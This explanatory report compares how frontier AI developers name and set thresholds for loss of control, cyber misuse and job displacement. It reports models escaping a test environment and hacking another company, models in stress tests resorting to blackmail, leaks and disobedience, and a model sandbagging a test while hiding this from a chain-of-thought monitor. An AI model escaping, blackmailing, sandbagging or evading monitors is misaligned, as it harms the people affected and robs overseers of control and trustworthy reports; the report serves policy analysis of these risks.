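# Loss of control, cyber misuse and economic displacement in frontier AI developers' risk statements

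## The three risks and the documents that name them

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Three risks recur in the statements these companies publish about the dangers of their own work. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. Cyber misuse means that a person or group uses a model to carry out or scale cyberattacks. Economic displacement means that workers lose jobs, pay or bargaining power because AI takes over their tasks.

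California's Senate Bill 53, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent, able to act over many steps with tools such as a browser, when someone adds a scaffold, which is a program that gives the model a goal, carries out the actions it outputs and feeds back the results. The UK government's 2023 discussion paper *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* gives the early example of AutoGPT, whose scaffold had GPT-4 split a large goal into sub-tasks, hand those to other copies of itself, save notes to a memory and browse the internet, all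 without any change to the model itself. A better scaffold can therefore bring out abilities that an earlier test missed, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats any one-off test of capability as a lower bound partly for this reason.

### Three plain cases

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models being tested had escaped their test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, which went well beyond their task (ABC News, *What are the top threats posed by AI*, 2026). This was a small-scale loss of control. People fear a larger one, in which AI escapes oversight, takes over vital infrastructure and kills millions. Analysts who spoke to ABC News disagreed sharply about how likely that is, and some thought it vague and far-fetched.

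Loss of control can happen without an AI system escaping. In a briefing for a parliamentary debate in January 2026, the House of Lords Library distinguishes an active form, in which AI systems undermine human control, from a passive one, in which people stop exercising proper oversight. People may do so because they find the system's decisions too fast or too opaque to follow, trust it too much, or feel that competitors leave them no choice. For example, an accounts office is drifting into the passive form if it approves every payment its AI agent proposes because the agent has been right all year.

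In 2025, hackers, very likely from a Chinese state-sponsored group, used Anthropic's AI in an attack on about 30 companies and government agencies, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). This is a clear case of cyber misuse because the hostile purpose came from people, who used the model as a tool.

Economic displacement can cause harm even when nobody uses the model to attack anyone and it does what the buyer wanted. For example, a law firm might have a model draft the contracts its junior lawyers used to draft, and then hire half as many juniors. The UK government listed law, finance and IT among the sectors most exposed to disruption, but said that new kinds of work might roughly offset the losses.

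### The working vocabulary

A model's capability is what it can do when it tries or is made to try. To measure this in a model that is good at finding flaws in software, testers give it a program with a known hole, push it hard and see whether it writes working attack code. The model's propensity is what it tends to do unprompted in the conditions where people use it. A test of propensity could give the same model an ordinary job, such as speeding up a website, and check whether it breaks into a neighbouring server because that would be quicker.

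The three risks depend differently on a model's capability and its disposition. In cyber misuse, a hacker supplies the intent, so the risk depends mostly on the model's capability. Active loss of control requires both. The UK government wrote in 2023 that a system must have the disposition to reduce human control and the capabilities to succeed against countermeasures.

Misalignment, a mismatch between what a model pursues and what its developer or user intended, is the usual explanation for a bad propensity. The House of Lords Library cites a stress test in which researchers gave models harmless business goals in an imaginary company, and the models resorted to blackmailing officials, leaking sensitive information and disobeying commands. Because the researchers designed the scenario to apply pressure, the result is evidence that such behaviour can happen, but only weak evidence of how often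 it would happen in a real office.

A threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a developer's safety framework, its published rules for identifying and handling severe risks, requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches one of OpenAI's cyber thresholds if, given tools, it can find and exploit zero-day flaws (those unknown to the software's maker) in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A company can act on a threshold without proof that a model has reached it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, then an unreleased model. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it gave that finding and the Hugging Face incident as reasons to strengthen its monitoring and containment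 during training. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Safeguards are measures that reduce a risk. In Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), safeguards against misuse for chemical and biological weapons include classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs, and access controls for trusted users. Against misaligned models, the company recommends limits on what a model can reach inside the company, code review, and monitoring of the model's behaviour.

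Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Suppose a classifier stops 99 of every 100 requests for attack code. The residual risk then depends on how many people ask and how much harm the answers that get through can do. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds the level the company judges acceptable, unless further measures bring the risk down to that level.

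### What each kind of statement commits a company to

An executive's essay commits the company to very little. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published a blog post about "serious" risks, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote on the social network X that AI could go "very badly". ABC News counted both among a series of statements calling for a slowdown, but such a call does not commit a company to slow down. California's SB 53 does forbid a frontier developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, except for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. The ban is not limited to formal documents, but the courts would have to decide whether a chief executive's personal blog counts as the developer's statement.

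Policy proposals mostly ask others to act. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Action Plan* sets out five pillars for national cyber defence, but it also describes the company's own programme, which gives vetted defenders more capable and more permissive models in graduated tiers. That description is useful as a statement of OpenAI's strategy, though the company could easily change it.

A safety framework carries more weight, but not all of its lines are equally binding. Anthropic calls its policy a "voluntary framework" and separates commitments from goals and recommendations. The commitments include publishing regular risk reports and protecting staff who report breaches of the policy. A separate roadmap sets out public goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments, though it will openly grade its progress towards them. The most demanding safety standards are recommendations for the whole industry,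 and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The policy's main table lists these recommendations beside the company's own plans, so it is easy to misquote a recommendation as something Anthropic has promised.

OpenAI has two frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, sets out the company's own approach. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy very capable models until it has built safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

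SB 53 has made these documents somewhat more binding by requiring large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Developers still choose their own thresholds, and they may revise the framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic addresses statutory requirements in compliance documents separate from its voluntary policy.

System cards and risk reports contain more evidence than promises. Developers publish a system card with a new model to report how they tested it and what they found. A system card can also serve as the transparency report that California's SB 53 requires at each release. A risk report covers the company's overall risk position at a given date. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months, covering all its public models and some in internal deployment, meaning use within the company.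 Each report must state the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic also commits to maintaining the safeguards a report describes or reporting noteworthy departures from them.

The practice grew out of a difficulty with the older policy, which required Anthropic to make a written case about misalignment once a model crossed a certain threshold for automating AI research. By February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and rested on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, and released its first full risk report under the new policy the same month.

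### How loss of control became a named risk

Alan Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, told listeners to a BBC radio discussion programme that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control, as in Samuel Butler's Victorian novel *Erewhon*. He also said that intellectuals would fear for their jobs. Turing thus raised both loss of control and economic displacement in one short talk, more than seventy years before companies gave them separate headings.

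The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, explained how people could lose control of a machine. He rejected the belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in, noting that checkers programs could already beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of learning. If a machine works faster than its operators can follow, he reasoned, they may understand what it is doing only after it has finished. He compared them to a patient with ataxia, who has healthy muscles but cannot stand because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. Operators may likewise have a working off switch but not know they need to use it until it is too late.

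In most of his 1960 article, Wiener argues that trouble starts when people give a badly stated objective to a machine that acts too quickly for them to interrupt, so they had better be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they "really desire". Getting this wrong is now called misalignment. In his most everyday example, a machine runs a bottle factory for maximum output, and the owner goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener's main point is narrower and better than the ABC News summary, which has him warning that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that humans could not stop them.

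Companies and governments began putting the idea into official documents in 2023. OpenAI credits METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, with first proposing what became known as responsible scaling policies (RSPs). Anthropic issued its own on September 19 of that year. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy set out capability levels and the protections each would need, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time.

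Six weeks later the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its discussion paper put labour market disruption under societal harms, cyberattack under misuse, and loss of control under its own heading. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) similarly separate loss of control from the risks of integrating AI into society, such as crime, election disruption and inequality. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union distinguished intentional misuse from "unintended issues of control" and voiced special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration mentions employment only in a list of areas where AI was already in use.

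These papers are now dated. In 2023, the UK government wrote that no AI system could persist, copy itself and adapt on its own across computer networks, and called catastrophic loss of control "hypothetical and hotly disputed". That risk is still disputed, but the description of what models could do applies to those of the GPT-4 era.

Anthropic completely rewrote its policy on February 24, 2026, and the July 2026 version no longer contains the general promise to pause. Anthropic argues that if one developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It still promises to delay as needed if it has a highly capable model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the change written in a personal capacity, points out that the company could always revise its policy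 and had said so in the text. That is a fair defence of the change, but it would apply equally to dropping any promise in the current version. OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, eWeek reported.

The larger change since Bletchley is that governments have drawn on the companies' own documents to write laws. GovAI traces California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act in part to the voluntary frameworks. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, then signed SB 53 in September 2025 with an effective date of January 1, 2026. In the statute's opening findings, the legislature lists AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but not job losses, as examples of catastrophic risk.

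## How developers separate the three risks

The leading developers leave job losses out of their safety frameworks, as California's legislature did in its examples of catastrophic risk, even though the companies' leaders often name all three risks together. The risks differ in who, if anyone, intends the harm. In cyber misuse, a person intends it. In loss of control, an AI system acts against the intent of the people who made it or use it. In economic displacement, the system does what its buyer wanted, and its ordinary use harms workers.

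Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have worked this rule out most explicitly. They sort dangers by cause rather than subject, and *Risk Areas*, an online summary of their 2025 report on AI safety, lists four areas. In misuse, the user is the adversary, such as a hacker who has a model help attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI is the adversary and takes actions that it knows its developer did not intend. Mistakes involve no adversary. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a line and black out a district because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, so changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls could not prevent them.

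The researchers chose these areas because each calls for different remedies. A developer can counter misuse by restricting access and watching for suspicious activity. To counter misalignment, it has to train and supervise the model better, and also guard its own systems in case the training fails. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and redundancy, should handle most mistakes. The researchers leave structural risks to society because they do not think developers can solve them by technical means alone.

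Economic displacement fits best among the structural risks, though the closest example in the summary is AI undermining people's sense of achievement by doing more of their work. The summary also lists the gradual loss of human control over political and economic decisions as a structural risk. This is the passive form of loss of control, and it includes cases where staff across an industry stop checking what their agents do. The scheme classes the active form, in which an agent deliberately evades its overseers, as misalignment.

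The word "knows" separates misalignment from a mistake. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's backups to free up disk space. This is misalignment if the agent knew that its developer and the customer would object, and a mistake if it didn't. The damage and the logged commands are the same in both cases, so an investigator would need evidence about the model's reasoning to tell them apart.

### Amodei's three lists

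Dario Amodei of Anthropic published three essays on AI risk in January, June and September 2026, and his list of risks changed each time. *The Adolescence of Technology* asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027, and to consider what a national security adviser should fear from this "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

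He separates most of the risks by whose goals the country serves. It may have hostile goals of its own, which he calls autonomy risks. It may follow instructions, like a country of mercenaries, so that terrorists can use some of its people. A dictator or a rogue company may control it and use it to seize power. Or it may take part peacefully in the world economy, but so effectively that it causes mass unemployment or concentrates wealth. He adds a fifth risk, that rapid change from all the new technology will destabilise the world.

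Amodei discusses cyberattacks in one paragraph of this essay, in the part on destruction by individuals and small groups. Most of that part is about biological weapons, because he thinks cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and sees some hope that defenders can keep up. He argues that large-scale destruction by either means takes motive and ability, and that one person seldom has both. Somebody with the training to release a plague usually has a promising career and a lot to lose. A model that guides an angry amateur through the work supplies the missing ability, so a developer's safeguards have to stop the model from giving that help.

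In autonomy risks, the harmful aim comes from the AI system itself. Amodei rejects both the view that a model trained to follow instructions cannot become dangerous unprompted and the view that training inevitably leads capable models to seek power. He describes training as closer to growing something than building it, and says it has already produced deception, blackmail and cheating. Even without a settled wish for power, a model might learn from science fiction to expect rebellion, or conclude that it is in a video game and must defeat all the other players. Acting "against intent" therefore covers any coherent, destructive behaviour that nobody asked for.

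Amodei discusses economic disruption fourth, after setting the security risks aside or assuming they are solved. The order is weak evidence of how much he worries about each risk. In 2025 he predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and he defends that forecast at length in the essay.

By June, cyberattack had moved to the top of the list because, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models pose very real risks to cybersecurity. Anthropic's summary, published under the same title, says the model had discovered thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei believed that biological risks might soon follow and that serious autonomy risks might come not long after.

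He proposed that qualified third parties test the largest models for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research and development that could accelerate the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. He compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's regulation of air safety in the United States.

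Anthropic's (2026) Advanced AI Framework, the detailed proposal published alongside the essay, is less strict. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would run their own tests, publish a summary of the results and, within six months of the law's enactment, start engaging at least one independent evaluator. Anthropic gives a range of options for the blocking power and suggests that policymakers could begin with a less restrictive one. Under one option, the responsible agency would have to sue to get a model restricted. Under another, it could act only on specified violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own assessment of the risk.

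Anthropic chose the four risks because it considers the potential harm severe, difficult to reverse and plausibly enabled by frontier AI in the near term. Job loss is not one of the four, though it fits these criteria to some extent. In the June essay, Amodei calls enduring job displacement "undesirable and dangerous" and fears that the economy could get stuck in a state of very fast growth and very high inequality. Job loss is left out because Anthropic follows existing state law in tying catastrophic risk to significant death, injury or damage. Automated research isn't a harm of that kind either, but Anthropic includes it because it could bring the other three risks closer.

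Anthropic deals with job loss in a separate Economic Policy Framework, which covers preparing workers and sharing the gains. As a result, a bad finding on loss of control could keep a model off the market, but a finding about jobs could not. Amodei wants the power to block releases limited to the four risks, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. If a model passed every test and call centres then used it to replace most of their staff, its release would still be lawful, and any remedy would have to come from tax and employment policy.

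This division makes sense because testers can measure how well a model writes attack code but not how many clerks an insurance company will dismiss, which depends on managers, prices and whether customers buy more insurance once it gets cheaper. The division is also convenient for Anthropic, which sells tools that automate office work. Displacement is the risk most likely to grow when customers use the product as intended, and under this proposal no regulator could block a model because of it.

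The four risks in Amodei's June list are better understood as the dangers for which he thinks testing a model, and blocking it if necessary, is a suitable remedy. The list should not be read as a ranking, because it omits other serious risks, including seizure of power as well as job loss. In January, he had written that people should probably worry substantially more about governments and large organisations using AI to seize power than about destruction by small groups. In June, he treats seizure of power as a matter of civil liberties and the limits of the state.

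Loss of control is the least developed of the three original risks in the June proposal. Anthropic recommends 15 measures to make society more resilient to cyberattack, including a reserve of spare hardware for power and water companies. It calls the agenda for loss of control and automated research together "less mature" and names two promising directions: ways to detect and respond to AI systems that have escaped their developers' control, and the technical means to contain them or switch them off. The one-line description of loss of control in the company's summary is nearly circular, warning that systems acting "outside of their developers' control" could get much harder to control. The corresponding line on cyber risk is more concrete, mentioning hospitals and the energy grid.

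*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) lists all three risks in one sentence, with loss of control now first, followed by misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and then serious economic disruption. Amodei gives two reasons for wanting slower progress, AI's growing role in building its own successors and the Hugging Face incident, and both concern control.

### OpenAI's definitions

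OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) to meet legal duties, so the document has to define risks more precisely than an essay does. It defines cyber offense as the risk of "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical systems. A model might do this by significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors or by increasing the impact of their operations, for example by automating the search for vulnerabilities or the writing of exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). The word "enabling" indicates that a person carries out the attack with the model's help.

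OpenAI defines loss-of-control risks as those "stemming from the inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". These include a model evading its developer's or user's controls, and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

The part of OpenAI's definition about crimes is broad and would seem to cover an agent that takes money from a customer's account to rent more computing power, even if engineers switch the agent off a minute later. Unlike Google DeepMind's definition of misalignment, OpenAI's doesn't directly refer to what the model knew. But theft generally requires intent, so someone deciding whether the agent's conduct qualifies would still have to consider what it was trying to do.

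The list of crimes in OpenAI's definition follows California's SB 53 but omits cyberattack, which the statute names in the same clause. A cyberattack that a model starts on its own is therefore hard to classify under the framework, because the model has not obviously enabled anyone and hacking is not one of the four crimes. The attack would still count as loss of control if the model evaded its controls or people could not reliably direct it.

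The framework's two other categories are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and harmful manipulation, such as election interference. It has no category for labour. OpenAI's general definition of systemic risk refers to severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses "arising from a single incident". Layoffs at thousands of employers over several years would not be a single incident, however large the total loss.

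The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI singles out the same four categories as OpenAI. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that other developers can copy, draws mainly on that code. Two companies' lists may therefore agree because they share a legal source, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the companies independently reached the same view of the risks.

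### The lists side by side

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) narrows the laboratory's four areas. It lists cyberattack under misuse, with CBRN threats and harmful manipulation. Misalignment, an exploratory area in the previous version, now shares a heading with machine learning research and development (ML R&D), meaning a model's ability to do AI research, because both could reduce society's ability to manage AI risks. Mistakes have no heading, and structural risks appear only as something that automated AI research could make worse.

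Anthropic groups risks differently in two documents. Its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key fields, but not for cyberattacks. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, written for California's SB 53, covers cyber offense, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control.

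Some other companies have shorter lists. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 has two headings, malicious use and loss of control. In 2024, the South Korean internet company NAVER also divided risks into loss of control and misuse. Meta's first Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks but had no heading for loss of control. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 that includes both cyber offense and loss of control.

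The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and many governments support, puts cyberattacks under malicious use, loss of control under malfunctions, and labour market impacts under systemic risks. This is close to Google DeepMind's division by cause, except that "malfunctions" covers both misalignment and mistakes. The report surveys the evidence on general-purpose AI for policymakers, so it need not be limited to risks that a developer could test for before a release.

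| Source | Cyber misuse | Loss of control | Economic displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2026 | Short passage under "Misuse for destruction" | "Autonomy risks" | "Economic disruption" |
| Anthropic, testing proposal, June 2026 | "Offensive cyber operations" | "Loss of control" | In a separate economic framework |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism | Losing control of AI systems | "Serious economic disruption" |
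| Anthropic, voluntary policy, July 2026 | No threshold | "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" | No threshold |
| Anthropic, compliance framework | "Cyber offense" | "AI sabotage and loss of control" | Not listed |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | "Cyber offense" | "Loss of control" | No category |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | "Cyber", under misuse | "ML R&D and Misalignment" | No category |
| xAI, August 2025 | Under malicious use | Loss of control | No category |
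| NAVER, 2024 | General category of misuse | Loss of control | No category |
| Meta, first framework, February 2025 | Cybersecurity | No category | No category |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, July 2025 | Cyber offense | Loss of control | No category of its own |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Under malicious use | Under malfunctions | Under systemic risks |

### Where the wording matters

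The labels "cyber", "cyber offense" and "offensive cyber operations" are nearly interchangeable. Each refers to a model helping people attack computer systems. The gap in Anthropic's voluntary policy is more than a difference of wording, but it probably reflects the company's high threshold for severity. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. A cyberattack could easily exceed the $1 billion that OpenAI mentions without being that severe.

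The labels for loss of control differ more in meaning, because "misalignment" refers to a cause, "sabotage" to an act and "loss of control" to an outcome. Any of them can occur without the others. For example, a misaligned model may remain under control because its developer gives it no access to anything important, and people can lose control of an aligned system by failing to monitor it.

Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent, without being told to, threatens to leak a supplier's private emails unless the supplier cuts its prices. This is loss of control by OpenAI's definition, because a human who did it would be guilty of extortion. Google DeepMind's researchers would call it misalignment if the agent knew that its developer did not intend such a threat. Anthropic's voluntary threshold covers systems whose sabotage could plausibly and irreversibly make a later global catastrophe much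 more likely. A purchasing agent is very unlikely to meet that threshold.

The agent's threat would probably not count as a reportable incident under Anthropic's June proposal either. Under that proposal, loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Two companies using different definitions could truthfully report very different numbers of loss-of-control incidents for the same behaviour.

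Anthropic's threshold also partly departs from the rule about intent. It covers AI systems that could carry out sabotage if "directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently". If an employee secretly trained a model to sabotage its successors, the case would therefore fall under the heading for misaligned AI, even though a person intended the harm. GovAI's label for this threshold in the February 2026 version of the policy, "high-stakes sabotage", describes it better than that heading does.

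Developers differ even more in how they classify automated AI research. Anthropic treats it as a separate risk, Google DeepMind pairs it with misalignment, and OpenAI lists self-improvement among the sources of loss of control. These differences are partly just in labeling, since all three companies worry that AI progress could outrun people's ability to manage it. But a company that classifies it only under loss of control could overlook how it could help attackers. Google DeepMind warns that someone who stole a model able to accelerate AI research could use it to develop more powerful models and other dangerous capabilities.

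A company's obligations depend partly on whether a risk comes from misuse or misalignment. Google DeepMind requires a finding that the remaining risk is acceptable before a model with dangerous cyber capabilities goes to outsiders. It doesn't require this finding for internal use, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by its own staff. For misalignment, it also requires the finding before high-risk internal deployments, such as letting a model build security infrastructure or automate AI research. OpenAI's framework similarly covers released models, and extends to internal use in some cases where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. The requirements differ because a hacker must first get access to a model, while a misaligned model could do damage as soon as employees use it.

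The risk category also changes which arguments can justify a release. When Google DeepMind assesses misuse, it may take into account that other companies already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards, since a hacker could use one of those instead. For misalignment, it looks at the model's propensities and the severity of related incidents, but does not list competitors' models as a consideration. That makes sense, because a rival's unsafe model does not make Google's own model less likely to sabotage Google's systems.

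On economic displacement, the lists differ mainly in whether they include it at all. Amodei names it in his essays, and the International AI Safety Report has a section on it, but no company in the table gives it a category in a safety framework. The word "systemic" can hide this difference because it is used in two senses. In the international report, it describes effects that spread through society as people adopt AI, including changes in employment. OpenAI uses "systemic risk" in a legal sense, for severe harm from the most advanced models, so its promise to assess systemic risks does not cover jobs.

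## How thresholds are set for cyberattack and for loss of control

After naming a risk, a company has to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. OpenAI offers the fullest example, with published tiers for both cyber misuse and loss of control. In September 2026, it found for the first time that a model had reached its highest cyber tier.

### From a named risk to a decision

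In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI first decides whether a risk deserves close tracking. An AI capability must have a plausible path to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm must be one that nobody could have caused in that way with the tools of about 2021, and it must be immediate or irreversible. OpenAI must also be able to measure the capability. This last condition matters a great deal for loss of control, because a danger that nobody can test for gets no binding threshold, however bad it would be.

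The company then writes threat scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three for cyber misuse: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, an attack that disrupts critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each, assessors asked whether Astra would reduce the skill, time, money or effort an attacker needs. They also considered harmful cyber actions the model starts without an attacker.

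OpenAI sets two thresholds for each tracked risk. A model reaches High if it significantly increases a danger that already exists, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. At High, the company requires safeguards before release. At Critical, it also requires them during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

Testing starts with automated evaluations. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score which suggests that the model may have reached a capability threshold. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, along with the best available scaffolds, because a determined attacker would try to get around refusals. A low score can help rule out a capability. A high score does not prove that the model has it, so the company may then order a "deep dive", such as an attack exercise by human experts or a study by an outside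 laboratory.

The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across OpenAI. It can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for more research. It then assesses a second report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each and the residual risk. The group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership decides, overseen by a committee of the board. The leaders who decide are therefore also responsible for the company's sales and competitive position. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team, which does this work, in July 2026, but the company says the team remains.

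OpenAI considers separate safeguards for malicious users and for misaligned models. For malicious users, it may argue that the model reliably refuses, that monitors would catch the person in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For misaligned models, it may argue that the model cannot cause the harm alone, that it reliably follows instructions, that overseers would stop it, or that it lacks access to the systems it would need.

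OpenAI may lower its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that the competitor has done so and conclude that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

### The tiers side by side

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets out three tiers for cyber offense and three for loss of control. The upper two cyber tiers closely match High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework.

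| Tier | Cyber offense | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives help that people could find in public sources, or material technical help with known methods of attack | Completes complex tasks below expert level; deceives only in narrow scenarios with heavy prompting |
| 2 | Lets small organisations scale up attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks; can reliably evade many forms of detection, including monitoring of its reasoning |
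| 3 | Builds working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Outperforms top experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods; monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control |

OpenAI calls the cyber tiers "measurable thresholds" and uses them to make decisions. It says the loss-of-control tiers "remain exploratory and may evolve substantially", except where they concern self-improvement.

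For the first cyber tier, an assessor compares the model's help with what a search engine or published manual already provides. The second tier requires evidence that the model removes a bottleneck. Real attacks are useful evidence but can be hard to interpret. The 2025 campaign in which hackers used Anthropic's AI showed that attackers would use a commercial model in a live operation. But the group was very likely state-sponsored, so it may have had the staff and skill to do much of the same work without AI. To place a model in the second tier, an assessor would need to know what a small group could do with the model that it could not do before.

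For the third cyber tier, testers can see directly whether an exploit works, for example whether the model takes control of a fully updated browser without help. Assessors still have to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended they must be.

The loss-of-control tiers combine a model's ability to do long, difficult work with its ability to hide what it is doing. These abilities need not rise together. For example, a model might run month-long engineering projects better than any human, while its written reasoning always reveals its attempts to conceal anything. It would be in Tier 3 for competence and Tier 1 for stealth, and OpenAI gives no rule for combining the two.

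Tier 3 also depends on the quality of the company's monitoring, so the same model could meet the tier at a company with poor monitors but not at one with excellent monitors. To show that a model has not reached Tier 3, an assessor must therefore show that the monitors would catch it. The tiers mostly describe capability, so a model could reach the top tier without any inclination to escape control.

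Astra's test results show how hard it is to assign a real model to a tier. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge, and to hide this from a monitor that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong, against nearly 100% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and this result looks a lot like Tier 2. In another test, Astra had to solve hard mathematics problems secretly while writing software, and a monitor noticed every time. An assessor would have to decide whether Astra's failure to hide this work keeps it out of Tier 2. OpenAI's preparedness findings on Astra rate it for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement, but do not settle this question.

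### How OpenAI has tracked autonomy since 2023

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked "Model Autonomy" as a single category. The second version, from April 2025, split it up. Self-improvement became a tracked category, alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical capabilities. The other parts of Model Autonomy moved to a list of "research categories", which have no High or Critical thresholds.

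Two research categories came directly from the old one. Long-range autonomy is a model's ability to carry out something as harmful as a major cyberattack without human direction. Autonomous replication and adaptation is its ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources. OpenAI added two more categories that bear on loss of control. Sandbagging is performing differently in safety tests than in real conditions, and undermining safeguards includes, for example, planting flaws in code meant to contain the model. OpenAI promised to develop better threat models and tests for all four.

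Under its framework, OpenAI therefore studies but does not track most of what people fear about active loss of control. It chose not to track long-range autonomy and replication because it judged that the threat models for them were not mature enough. It tracked self-improvement because a sudden acceleration in AI progress could have severe effects that are hard to predict, and because it had separate tests for this capability.

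A model reaches High for self-improvement if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be an improvement as large as the one between two OpenAI model generations, o1 and o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

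These thresholds trigger narrow safeguards. At High, the self-improvement category requires only better security controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the AI Lab Watch site, points out that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. It calls the framework's second version clearly better than the first but "totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks".

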